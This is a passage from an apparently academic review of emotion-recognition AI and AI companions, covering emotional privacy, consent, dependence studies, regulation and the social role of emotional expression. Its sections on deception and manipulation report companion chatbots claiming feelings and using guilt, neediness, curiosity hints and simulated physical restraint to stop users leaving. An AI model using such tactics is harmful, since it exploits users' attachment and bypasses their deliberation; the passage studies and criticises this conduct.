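Prégent's scenarios assume flawless software, so they don't settle whether mistakes violate privacy. On most accounts of privacy, a false inference is not in itself a violation. If software labels a calm passenger as angry, nobody has gained access to her feelings. Her complaint is more like that of someone a newspaper has printed a false story about.

She might still have a privacy complaint about how the software reached its conclusion. It used a real recording of her face, which the railway company may have had no right to analyse.

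A false inference about someone's emotions can also force them to reveal private facts. Suppose the hospital's system wrongly flags a surgeon as distressed because a new medication has raised her heart rate. She may have to tell her employer about the medication to get back to work.

If the minister does feel remorse but the app still reports 10 per cent, viewers who believe the app will give her face and words as little weight as an insincere minister's. Her expressive ability seems just as defeated, although nobody has learned what she feels. Prégent's standard therefore suggests that a system can defeat someone's expressive discretion without being accurate, as long as people believe it. Prégent's extension to imperfect systems doesn't quite cover this case, because it concerns systems that make emotions more readable, and a false score makes the minister's emotions harder to read. Accepting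 the point would make emotional privacy relevant to products already on sale, but it would also blur the line between exposing people and misrepresenting them.

Operators also can't defend a system by pointing to its errors, because those errors don't restore the privacy of the people it reads correctly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passengers are upset, and the software flags 80 of them along with 90 of the other 900. A flagged passenger now has a 47 per cent chance of being upset, compared with 10 per cent for passengers in general. The software has partly exposed 80 people and misrepresented 90, and nobody looking at the screen can tell the two groups apart.

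### What people say when asked

Roemmich and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed two groups of US adults in 2021 and 2022. One, of 300 people, matched the national population by age, sex and race. The other, of 385, deliberately included more people of colour, people of minority genders and people with experience of mental illness. Participants imagined their employer or healthcare provider using software to detect their emotions from records the employer or provider had already collected. They rated their comfort with this from 0 to 100 in 56 scenarios, which combined two settings, two kinds of data and 14 purposes.

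Average comfort was about 32.5 for employers and 50 for healthcare providers, with almost no difference between the two groups of respondents. People were slightly more comfortable with analysis of speech and text than of facial images, by 2.7 to 5.4 points.

People's comfort also depended on the organisation's purpose. The table shows how comfort in the nationally representative group differed from a scenario in which the organisation wanted general insights into people's wellbeing. Differences of less than about two points could easily be due to chance.

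| Purpose | Employer | Healthcare provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people at risk of harming others | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Infer mental health for groups only | +2.6 | −4.3 |
| Infer each individual's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Diagnose neurological disorders earlier | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Develop computer therapy programs | +1.7 | −7.9 |

These results fit contextual integrity fairly well, since participants' comfort with the same inference depended on who wanted it and why. Trust also had a large effect. A participant who scored 20 points higher on trust in their employer's handling of sensitive information was about 11 points more comfortable, other things being equal.

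Roemmich also presents predicted scores in which patients are less comfortable than workers, the reverse of the averages. Those predictions start from an imaginary respondent with zero trust and zero concern about privacy, so the averages better reflect what participants thought.

Comfort is an imperfect measure of privacy. People may dislike software because they expect it to be wrong, or feel comfortable with an intrusion because they are used to it. The participants were also paid online respondents imagining how they would feel. The survey can't establish a moral right to emotional privacy, but it is evidence against the idea that people stop minding once an organisation has the recording.

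Opinions of emotion AI are mixed. In interviews about its use on social media, Roemmich found that people thought it could do good by aiding academic research, widening access to wellbeing support and preventing serious harm. Their trust depended on whether the system was accurate, took account of context and led to a good outcome.

### Why consent is weak

Comfort with employers was low even though survey participants were told to assume that they had signed a consent form and that the organisation would not share their information.

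Consent works best when people know what they are agreeing to share, can limit it and can change their minds. A patient can read a medical record before releasing it, but someone who agrees to voice analysis doesn't know which feelings their voice will reveal next week, and may not have had those feelings yet. Prégent distinguishes emotional leaks that people can't prevent, such as blushing, from those they could hold back with effort, such as rolling their eyes. The effort is tiring, so on a bad day people may not manage it. They can withdraw consent to future recordings, but they can't undo what a manager has already learned from earlier ones.

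People also can't easily agree to share one emotion and withhold another. Marie might accept monitoring of her stress as a surgeon, but her body doesn't produce a separate signal for stress about the custody dispute. The woman on the platform has agreed to even less. She had to show her face to catch a train, which doesn't mean she agreed to have her emotions analyzed, just as speaking on a bus doesn't mean agreeing to be recorded.

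Prégent adds that consenting to particular disclosures is different from consenting to lose the ability to manage them. A limited waiver of that ability may be acceptable where emotional expression is marginal to the activity, as when an airport tells travellers about emotional analysis and offers faster screening to those who agree. Prégent thinks individual consent can't justify systematically taking away that ability in friendship, teaching and much professional work, because these depend on people being able to choose what they show.

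This may sound paternalistic, since Alfred is an adult who wanted to understand his stress, and people tell therapists their secrets and wear devices that track their sleep. His consent seems sufficient if he alone sees the results, but one person's consent can also change the choices open to others. Suppose most applicants for a job let an employer analyse their emotions during the interview. An applicant who refuses may look as if they have something to hide, and the employer can draw an inference from the refusal without analysing their face.

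## Simulated empathy, dependence and manipulation

Call-centre workers have no say in whether software scores their voices, but people choose to tell a chatbot about a bad day, and a warm reply gives them a reason to do it again. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell a continuing relationship with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

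Critics say that these systems deceive their users, make them dependent and manipulate them. Each charge needs its own evidence, because an honest chatbot could still make users dependent, and a chatbot can manipulate someone who has no attachment to it.

### Deception

Suppose a companion app greets a returning user with "I missed you". The case for calling this deceptive goes roughly like this:

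1. Simulated empathy of this kind suggests that the system cares about the user.
2. The system has no such feelings.
3. Users respond to the appearance by trusting the system, confiding in it and staying longer.
4. The developer knows this and benefits from it.
5. So the developer profits from a false impression that it helped to create, which is deceptive.

The company is the deceiver here, since a program need not intend to mislead anyone. Chavan and colleagues cite research in support of the third step, and add that the resulting trust depends on what users project onto humanlike behaviour. Someone who thinks AI systems might have feelings could dispute the second step, but a company that sends "I missed you" to every customer after a day's absence, with no idea whether it is true, is still being careless with the truth.

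A user who knows that a companion is software, with no human typing, can still believe that it has feelings or that it will be hurt if they stay away. The usual reply to the charge of deception is that nobody is fooled, because users know they are talking to a machine, but how well that reply holds depends on what the particular user believes.

Knowing that a companion is a computer program protects young children least. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. A ten-year-old may be able to say that the companion is a program without concluding that the promise means nothing. A 17-year-old can probably draw that conclusion, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect the two differently.

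A label informs a person with dementia only if they still understand it when the message arrives. Someone who understood it at breakfast may have forgotten it by lunchtime, and a relative's consent doesn't restore that understanding. The app could repeat the label with every message, but this risks upsetting the person each time.

A defender might say that comfort matters more than accuracy at that stage, and that a kind carer may let a mistaken belief pass. That is a serious reason, but it supports a judgement by someone who knows the person, not a setting that a company applies to all its customers. The comfort also may not depend on the pretence, since a device can answer the same question many times without claiming to have feelings. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in north-east China who talks to a smart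 speaker every day. She has a poor memory, though the article doesn't suggest dementia, and she likes that the speaker never gets impatient when she repeats a question.

The reply ought to work best for informed adults, and Kirk and colleagues' experiment offers a way to check this. They made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking", by adjusting a steering vector, a quantity added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warm versions produced jokes, expressions of emotion and sometimes claims of personal experience.

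Participants, who knew they were talking to AI, had a conversation every weekday for four weeks. Afterwards, those who had talked to a warm version rated AI systems 11 points higher on seeming conscious than those who had talked to a cold one. They were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, though most participants still thought it wasn't. A single conversation had no effect on that belief a month later.

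A friendlier tone does not seem to be evidence of machine consciousness, but repeated exposure can slightly shift people's beliefs even when they have been fully warned. An informed adult can enjoy simulated warmth without being objectionably deceived, much as a filmgoer cries at a film. The comparison fails once the app makes claims about itself to influence what the user does, because films do not use such appeals to keep people watching.

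Chavan and colleagues point out that even fully aware users can form deep attachments, so for informed adults the more pressing worry is how the attachment affects them.

### When attachment becomes dependence

A measure of dependence has to capture more than fondness, because missing a friend is not a disorder. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, used a questionnaire about feeling distressed when separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. The two usually go together, and the warning sign is that a person increasingly wants an experience while enjoying it less.

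*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) includes a user who felt sad about confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". If such users are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning users to different chatbots.

Fang and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, ran one of the largest such trials. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice, making nine groups.

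Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible explanations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to end the study lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than those who spent less. The association was strongest for emotional dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness.

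Although the trial was randomised, these results, its best known, depend on how long participants chose to talk beyond the minimum, so the heavy users may have differed from the start. Most people also showed little dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

Users of the engaging voice were less dependent than users of text, by 0.11, even though the voice was designed to be more expressive. This is evidence against the view that machines do more harm the more human they sound. But the researchers compared people who had used the chatbot for equal lengths of time, and the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. A developer therefore can't use the 0.11 difference to predict the overall effect of switching its users from text to voice. The advantages of voice also faded among people who used it most.

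### Warmer and colder versions of one model

Kirk and colleagues tested warmth more directly, because they varied warmth and little else. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Attachment grew over the same period, and participants with a warm version reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and almost 6 points more desire to seek AI companionship in future.

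From each person's ratings over time, the researchers classified 23 per cent as wanting the AI more while liking it less. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. When warmth was combined with emotional topics, as in a companion app, the rate rose to one extra person for every 11. These are patterns in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses. Part of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

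The effects on attachment peaked at about half the maximum warmth and then declined, perhaps because people found the warmest version off-putting. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and models had been getting warmer each year.

Warmth had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. Talking about personal matters rather than politics left people very slightly worse off emotionally, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. The researchers think the personal conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm, since people who discussed politics seemed to improve compared with a group who had talked to the AI only once. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

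### Relief that doesn't last

Companion apps seem to make people feel better for a while. In the week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were about a fifth less lonely after a conversation than before, and they had underestimated how much it would help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, describes research in which a companion reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, apparently because users felt heard.

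A longer trial had a different result. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-year students who spent two weeks either texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no better for loneliness than writing in the journal.

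The results are compatible if relief after a conversation doesn't accumulate. Sam improved students' mood compared with journaling, and Kirk and colleagues also found that conversations with a warm model lifted mood, though the effect shrank over the month. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students were more likely to reciprocate with a person than with Sam. If Li is right, making a chatbot more empathic won't fix the problem, because the user still has nobody to support.

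Some evidence also suggests that companion chatbots are not inherently addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chats with three weeks of word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which reviews the trial, the 183 participants found the word games more habit-forming. The students who used the chatbot Sam were less likely to continue afterwards than those who had texted a person.

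Volunteers told to chat for a few minutes a day may not resemble people who seek out a companion and keep it for years. Studies of real users address this problem but leave cause and effect unclear. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions* and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more deeply engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

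The associations Zhang and colleagues found are small. The coefficient linking intensity of use to time with people was −0.17, and the one linking time with people to well-being was about 0.14. Multiplying them gives roughly −0.02, so users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower in well-being through reduced time with people. The researchers also measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so chatbots may have crowded out friends, or people whose friends had moved away may have turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't take part in the second survey.

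*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months and found signs that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. Greater chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted greater chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling disconnected.

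Averages may hide a group that fares much worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who look to companions for emotional support. These people would also gain the most if companions worked. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reports that dependence and displacement have been documented in some groups, but that nobody has yet measured how far chatbots cause them across the population. It rates the evidence for structured therapy chatbots, which deliver specific exercises, as stronger than that for open-ended companions.

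AI companions look most promising for older people, but trials haven't yet shown whether they reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials with 190 participants. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be an enormous benefit or a large harm. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a more encouraging study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker were less lonely two months later. But healthier or more sociable people may have used the speaker more often, which could explain the difference.

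### Persuasion and manipulation

The charge of manipulation doesn't depend on attachment, because a person can manipulate somebody they have just met. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina adapts a definition from the philosopher Michael Klenk: manipulation occurs when an injustice gives someone a belief, desire or emotion they would not otherwise have had, and the victim lacks access to the influencer's real reasons.

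Farina contrasts two cases of influence. In the first, a friend who knows you want to exercise more but hate running alone texts to invite you for a run, and you know why the friend is doing it. In the second, Shakespeare's Iago makes Othello jealous with lies and hides why he is telling them. Othello would not otherwise have felt that jealousy, and he acts on it by killing his wife.

From this Farina builds an argument about AI:

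1. A well-designed system can induce or dampen people's emotions, and so affect what they do.
2. Emotions influence practical deliberation, in which people check a possible action against their own values and goals.
3. So such a system can interfere with people's deliberation.
4. People count as autonomous because they can deliberate in this way.
5. So such a system can restrict their autonomy.

Reading emotions makes the interference more efficient, because the operator can choose its moment and then check whether the attempt worked.

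Much of the argument depends on the second step, which Farina offers two ways to support. On the stronger view, moral judgements are emotions, and reasoning only justifies them afterwards. This would give enormous power to anyone who can control emotions. But if all deliberation works this way, the friend who proposes a run also bypasses your reasoning, so that can't be what distinguishes Iago from the friend.

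The argument works better with the weaker view, that emotions make our values more noticeable, as when anger at an insult draws attention to the importance of respect. If so, someone who induces an emotion that doesn't fit the situation distorts the evidence a person uses to deliberate. A charity's photograph of a flooded village may cause pity, but pity fits a flood, and people know why the charity printed the picture. Guilt about abandoning a program that can't be hurt doesn't fit the situation.

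The requirement about reasons leads to a practical test, which is whether the influence still works once the user knows the reason for it. A companion app might detect loneliness in a user's messages at one in the morning and then offer a paid subscription, with the line "I wish we could talk for longer", because lonely users are more likely to pay. If the offer stops working once the user knows this, it depended on concealment. By contrast, a person who asks an app to warn them when they are getting too angry to drive knows the reason for the warning, and would probably want it to work better. Farina accepts that influence of this sort can be beneficial.

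Farina follows Klenk in holding that people can manipulate others through negligence, without planning to, as when somebody spreads a rumour without caring whether it is true. A developer could therefore be at fault for training a chatbot to maximise the time users spend in the app and never checking how it keeps them there.

### How companion apps respond to goodbye

Farina is mainly concerned with future systems that read emotions accurately, but a much cruder method of manipulation already works. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment when a user says goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, users said goodbye in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations, and the share could exceed half in long conversations. A farewell is useful to a company because it shows when a customer is about to leave.

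The researchers audited six apps by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations per app. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye, and two people judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37 per cent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.

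The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The chatbots also implied that they would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss and described physical restraint. In a few replies, they ignored the goodbye.

The audit is good evidence of what a new user would encounter, but weaker evidence that anyone designed it. On Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises millions of characters made by its users. A vampire character, for example, may be clingy because a fan wrote him that way. On Farina's account, the company is still responsible, since it could have checked how the characters behave, as the researchers did.

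De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply varied at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
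| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A hint that there was one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The ratios look dramatic because hardly anyone stayed after the ordinary goodbye, and the largest gain was only about 80 seconds. But for a company that handles millions of farewells, gains of that size could add up to a lot of extra time.

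The hint kept participants writing by making them curious, while the other replies did so partly by making them angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to build up a sense of obligation. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. One participant told Jessie, "You have been more than enough." People can apparently follow the manners of a human goodbye without believing that anybody will be hurt, which is another reason a label saying "this is AI" offers limited protection.

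Jessie did not need to read anyone's emotions, because the replies were fixed in advance and triggered only by the farewell. A system can therefore manipulate people even if it recognizes emotions inaccurately, although accurate recognition could make the manipulation worse by showing which reply would work on each person.

In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more likely to say they would quit the app, speak badly of it and see grounds for legal action. Needy and coercive replies had the strongest effect. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to stop using those replies, but less reason to stop using the hint, which kept people on the app longest.

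### How regulators define dependence

China has gone furthest in regulating dependence by law. Its Interim Measures on humanlike interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education, so a helpline bot with a soothing voice would normally fall outside them.

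Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder that the content comes from AI. Providers must also issue reminders after every two consecutive hours of use. Latham & Watkins describe the two-hour reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, whereas Yang describes it as applying to all users.

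The Measures ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require providers to get a guardian's consent before offering other humanlike services to children under 14. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), which would be small for a large technology firm, but the authorities can also order a service to stop.

None of this establishes where attachment ends and dependence begins. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on regulating these services more precisely, criticise the definitions and the use of a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They would take people's mental condition into account. That would fit the evidence better, since a socially isolated 40-year-old may be at greater risk than a 70-year-old with a busy family. But it would also require providers to collect data on their users' mental health, which is among the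 most sensitive emotional data there is.

The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Before that, the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, although general laws such as the AI Act could apply to them (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). Article 14 of the proposal would require providers of companions and general chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would have to assess the risks before release. Social networks and games would not be allowed to switch on an embedded companion automatically or encourage minors to use it.

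Roeingh observes that the proposal doesn't ban emotional engagement and that it relies on an unclear boundary. A companion is useful because it can comfort a lonely teenager, but that comfort might also lead to dependence. Roeingh's examples of the grey area include a bot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. A regulator could check for the first two in an afternoon, as De Freitas and colleagues' audit shows, but the third may appear only after months.

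California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, is narrower. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law imposes no general duty to avoid creating dependence. Comparing Chinese and American rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) describes the American approach as letting adults decide what their artificial relationships should be like, with legal intervention in extreme cases such as self-harm. In Xin's account, China treats users as vulnerable and the relationship as a matter of public concern.

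### Do the rules match the evidence?

Of these requirements, China's rule about leaving fits the research especially well. When a user asks to stop, the provider must end the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. That would rule out the replies that kept people talking to Jessie.

The evidence gives less support to reminders that users are talking to an AI. Kirk and colleagues' participants knew this and still became attached, in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day. A reminder after two hours would have reached hardly any of these people, though it could still help the small number who talk to a companion all evening.

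The KIDS Act would also stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The rationale is that a companion feels more like a friend if it remembers yesterday's argument. Roeingh points out that memory can also protect a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before, hence the exception. Kirk and colleagues tested memory by giving only some versions access to earlier chats, and it mostly made little difference. People even found warm versions without memory more personalised. The participants were adults and the trial lasted four weeks, so memory might matter more for children over a year. So far, though, the evidence supports the rule against simulated relationships better than the rule against memory.

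The scope of such rules is also a problem. Britain plans to ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, but McStay (2026) objects in *Intimate Functionality* that teenagers mostly turn to ChatGPT, and as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. A law that covers only apps sold as girlfriends and boyfriends would miss them. The EU proposal includes general chatbots, but it would apply a vague standard to nearly every chatbot a teenager might use.

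### Would restrictions hurt lonely people?

TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* (2026), titled after a therapist's remark, asks whether other countries should follow China in restricting chatbots. The objection behind the remark is that restrictions will most hurt people with nobody else to talk to, who will lose a chatbot without gaining a friend.

Sudden withdrawal of a companion or its features can hurt users. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects are likely to vary with the relationship and with how the company handles the change. China's Measures require providers to give advance notice before closing a service, which should help a little. But companies may remove more than the law demands. The Measures forbid virtual partners only for minors, yet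 Yang reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI platforms, suspended features that let users create romantic companions and recreations of dead relatives.

There is little evidence of lasting benefit, which weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because even an hour's relief is worth something to a person who is miserable. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, the student study's senior author, noted that students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated elderly adults. Nobody has yet tested this well enough to justify either taking companions away from these adults or providing companions in place of visits.

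The objection also has real force against banning companions for adults or making every chatbot cold, but almost none against requiring apps to let people go when they say goodbye. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 farewells, so an app can evidently support users without pressuring them to stay. Chen Xiulan would lose nothing if the law required her speaker to stop when she asked, but she would lose a good deal if its manufacturer, worried about a vague ban on dependence, made it answer her less patiently.

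## Relations between people when feelings can be read

Emotion recognition can give one person in a conversation a reading of what the other feels. In *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) asks how this would affect everyday relations if the reading were correct.

### An ideal system

The chapter's "ideal" system is the software imagined in the dissertation's scenarios, which reads people's inner states without error and in real time. Prégent sets aside the errors of today's systems because most criticism of emotion AI is about those errors and would no longer apply if engineers fixed them. Companies that sell the technology already argue that people would be more honest with themselves and each other if their feelings could be read.

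Prégent argues that such a system is possible even if Barrett is right that emotions have no fixed signatures. The system could learn complicated patterns that differ from person to person, and use words like "anger" only as convenient labels for its output.

### What people do with an expression

A mother may smile spontaneously because she is happy, or deliberately to encourage a toddler to take a few more steps. Engineers prefer to work with spontaneous expressions, which track feelings more closely, but Prégent argues that deliberate ones matter more in social life.

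People use words to promise, order and describe. In *How to Do Things with Emotional Expressions*, Scarantino (2017) draws on the philosophy of language to argue that they do similar things with their faces and voices. Someone who glares at a driver for blocking their driveway shows anger, but also presents the blocked driveway as a slight, demands that the driver move and, to some degree, commits to taking things further. This commitment is looser than a stated intention, because the angry person can wait to see how the driver reacts.

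In *The emerging view of emotion as social information*, Van Kleef proposes that emotional expressions make social situations less ambiguous because observers can learn from them about a person's feelings, goals and intentions. Observers may respond with a feeling of their own or draw an inference from the expression.

*The Social Effects of Emotions* (van Kleef and Côté, 2022) presents extensive evidence for both responses. In a classic experiment, babies at the edge of an apparent drop were more likely to cross it if a caregiver on the far side looked happy rather than afraid. Negotiators tend to concede more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, because they infer that the angry one is tough. Apologies reduce blame and punishment among children, and aggression among adults. Van Kleef and Côté think it matters little, in explaining such effects, whether the person feels what they display.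 Tears, for example, usually bring comfort whether they come from distress or from a wish for support.

Fischer and Sauter (2017), in *What the Theory of Affective Pragmatics Does and Doesn't Do*, point out that a person who grimaces at a disgusting film while alone is probably not communicating with anyone. They also doubt that every expression informs, demands and commits at once. These objections do not refute Prégent's argument, which requires only that some expressions do these things in some contexts.

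In Scarantino's theory, a glare means anger because glaring and anger tend to occur together. Fischer and Sauter ask a more awkward question, which is whether this is still true when people glare on purpose. Scarantino also holds that a display is sincere only if the person has the emotion, and that a threat loses force once the other side discovers the anger is missing. So the theory supports the idea that people use expressions to do things, such as threaten, but it also suggests that expressions work partly because observers believe the feeling is real.

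Prégent uses the term "epistemic friction" for the situation in which observers have enough evidence to make a good guess about someone's feelings but not enough to be sure. Someone may think a friend is angry, then decide she is only tired, or ask her, or let the matter drop. Prégent argues that apologies, reassurance and tact all depend on this friction.

### Four ordinary acts

A man apologises to his sister for shouting at her. He is still irritated but knows he was wrong, so he softens his voice and lowers his eyes. Her phone displays "irritation". The reading is correct, but it doesn't show whether he accepts that he was wrong or will behave better, which she needs to know. In Prégent's view, an apology is sincere if the person stands by it and acts on it over time, even if some irritation remains. But the sister may reject the apology because of the reading, and then he can't begin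 to make amends until his irritation has passed. People often commit themselves before their feelings have changed. They forgive someone while still getting over the resentment, or promise to be patient when they know it will be hard. Prégent calls such expressions aspirational.

Even if a more capable system also reported that the brother is determined to do better, that may not be enough to save the apology. No sensor could determine in advance how firm his determination is, and he may not know himself until their next quarrel.

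In the second case, a doctor is afraid for a patient but speaks calmly to reassure them. The system reveals the fear, and the patient, who was using the doctor's manner to judge how worried to be, is no longer reassured. This case is less clear-cut than Prégent suggests, because the patient has a right to know about the danger. If the doctor has explained the risks honestly, the calm voice is part of good care and revealing the fear only adds alarm. The patient has a real complaint if the calm voice is hiding bad news, but the system's reading is a poor way to find that out, since the doctor might be nervous about a new procedure rather than pessimistic about the patient.

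A smaller harm arises when a system reads the feeling behind a polite smile. For example, a host may smile through mild irritation when a guest stays too late. The guest may already suspect this, but both can behave as if nothing were wrong while the irritation goes unmentioned. Once it appears on a phone, somebody has to respond to it. Metapsychology's *Concealment And Exposure*, a review of a book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, summarises Nagel's view that people could not deal with one another at all without screening out much of their inner lives.

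Leaving things unmentioned can also protect people who behave badly. MIT's *Why open secrets are a big problem* (2024) describes the philosopher Sam Berstler's work on facts that everybody knows but nobody acknowledges, such as misconduct by the head of an office. Keeping quiet about a host's irritation is much better than keeping quiet about misconduct, so one can defend tact without defending every open secret.

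Prégent's last case is a teacher who hides frustration from a struggling student. If the student sees the system's reading of that frustration, it spoils the teacher's encouragement, and a student who was about to try again may give up. If a supervisor sees it, the teacher could get a worse appraisal for having felt frustrated, even if the encouragement worked. Prégent argues that the patience we expect from teachers and the even temper we expect from judges are matters of conduct, so a teacher who feels irritated but contains it has done the job.

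### Why accuracy can count against a system

Prégent's argument can be put in six steps:

1. People use emotional expressions to do things, such as apologise or reassure, as well as to show what they feel.
2. These acts depend on other people responding to the expression without checking it against the feeling.
3. People who have a reading they trust will tend to check the expression against it, and let the reading decide.
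4. The more accurate a system is, the more reason people have to trust it.
5. So a more accurate system can do more damage to these acts.
6. So accuracy alone doesn't justify using a system where these acts matter, and it can be a reason for restraint.

Inaccurate systems can also do harm, and the fourth step doesn't imply otherwise. A false score can spoil an apology if people believe it, as in the minister's case. But the brother can at least tell his sister that an unreliable system often gets things wrong, which he couldn't say of an ideal one.

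People can recognise an emotion correctly and still misjudge the person expressing it. Van Kleef and Côté describe a study of jury decisions in which anger helped white men to sway the verdict, while other jurors dismissed angry women and African Americans as "emotional". Those jurors had recognised the anger, so a more accurate reading of it would not have corrected their judgement.

The closest evidence for the third step, a claim about how people behave, comes from an experiment on lies. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had 2,040 people each judge whether a stranger's written statement about their weekend plans was true. The judges knew that half the statements were false. Without software, they accused only 19 per cent of the writers of lying and were no more accurate than chance. When the researchers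 offered a lie-detection program's prediction for a small fee, 31 per cent of judges asked for it. Most of those who received it followed it, which increased accusations.

Not everyone defers to software, though. Only 40 per cent of those who were automatically given the prediction followed it, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. This suggests that the third step applies most to people who seek a verdict, such as a suspicious spouse.

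The program was correct roughly 67 per cent of the time. The published figures are enough to work out what following it would mean.

| | Liars accused | Honest writers accused |
|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 16% | 23% |
| Someone who always followed the program | 81% | 47% |

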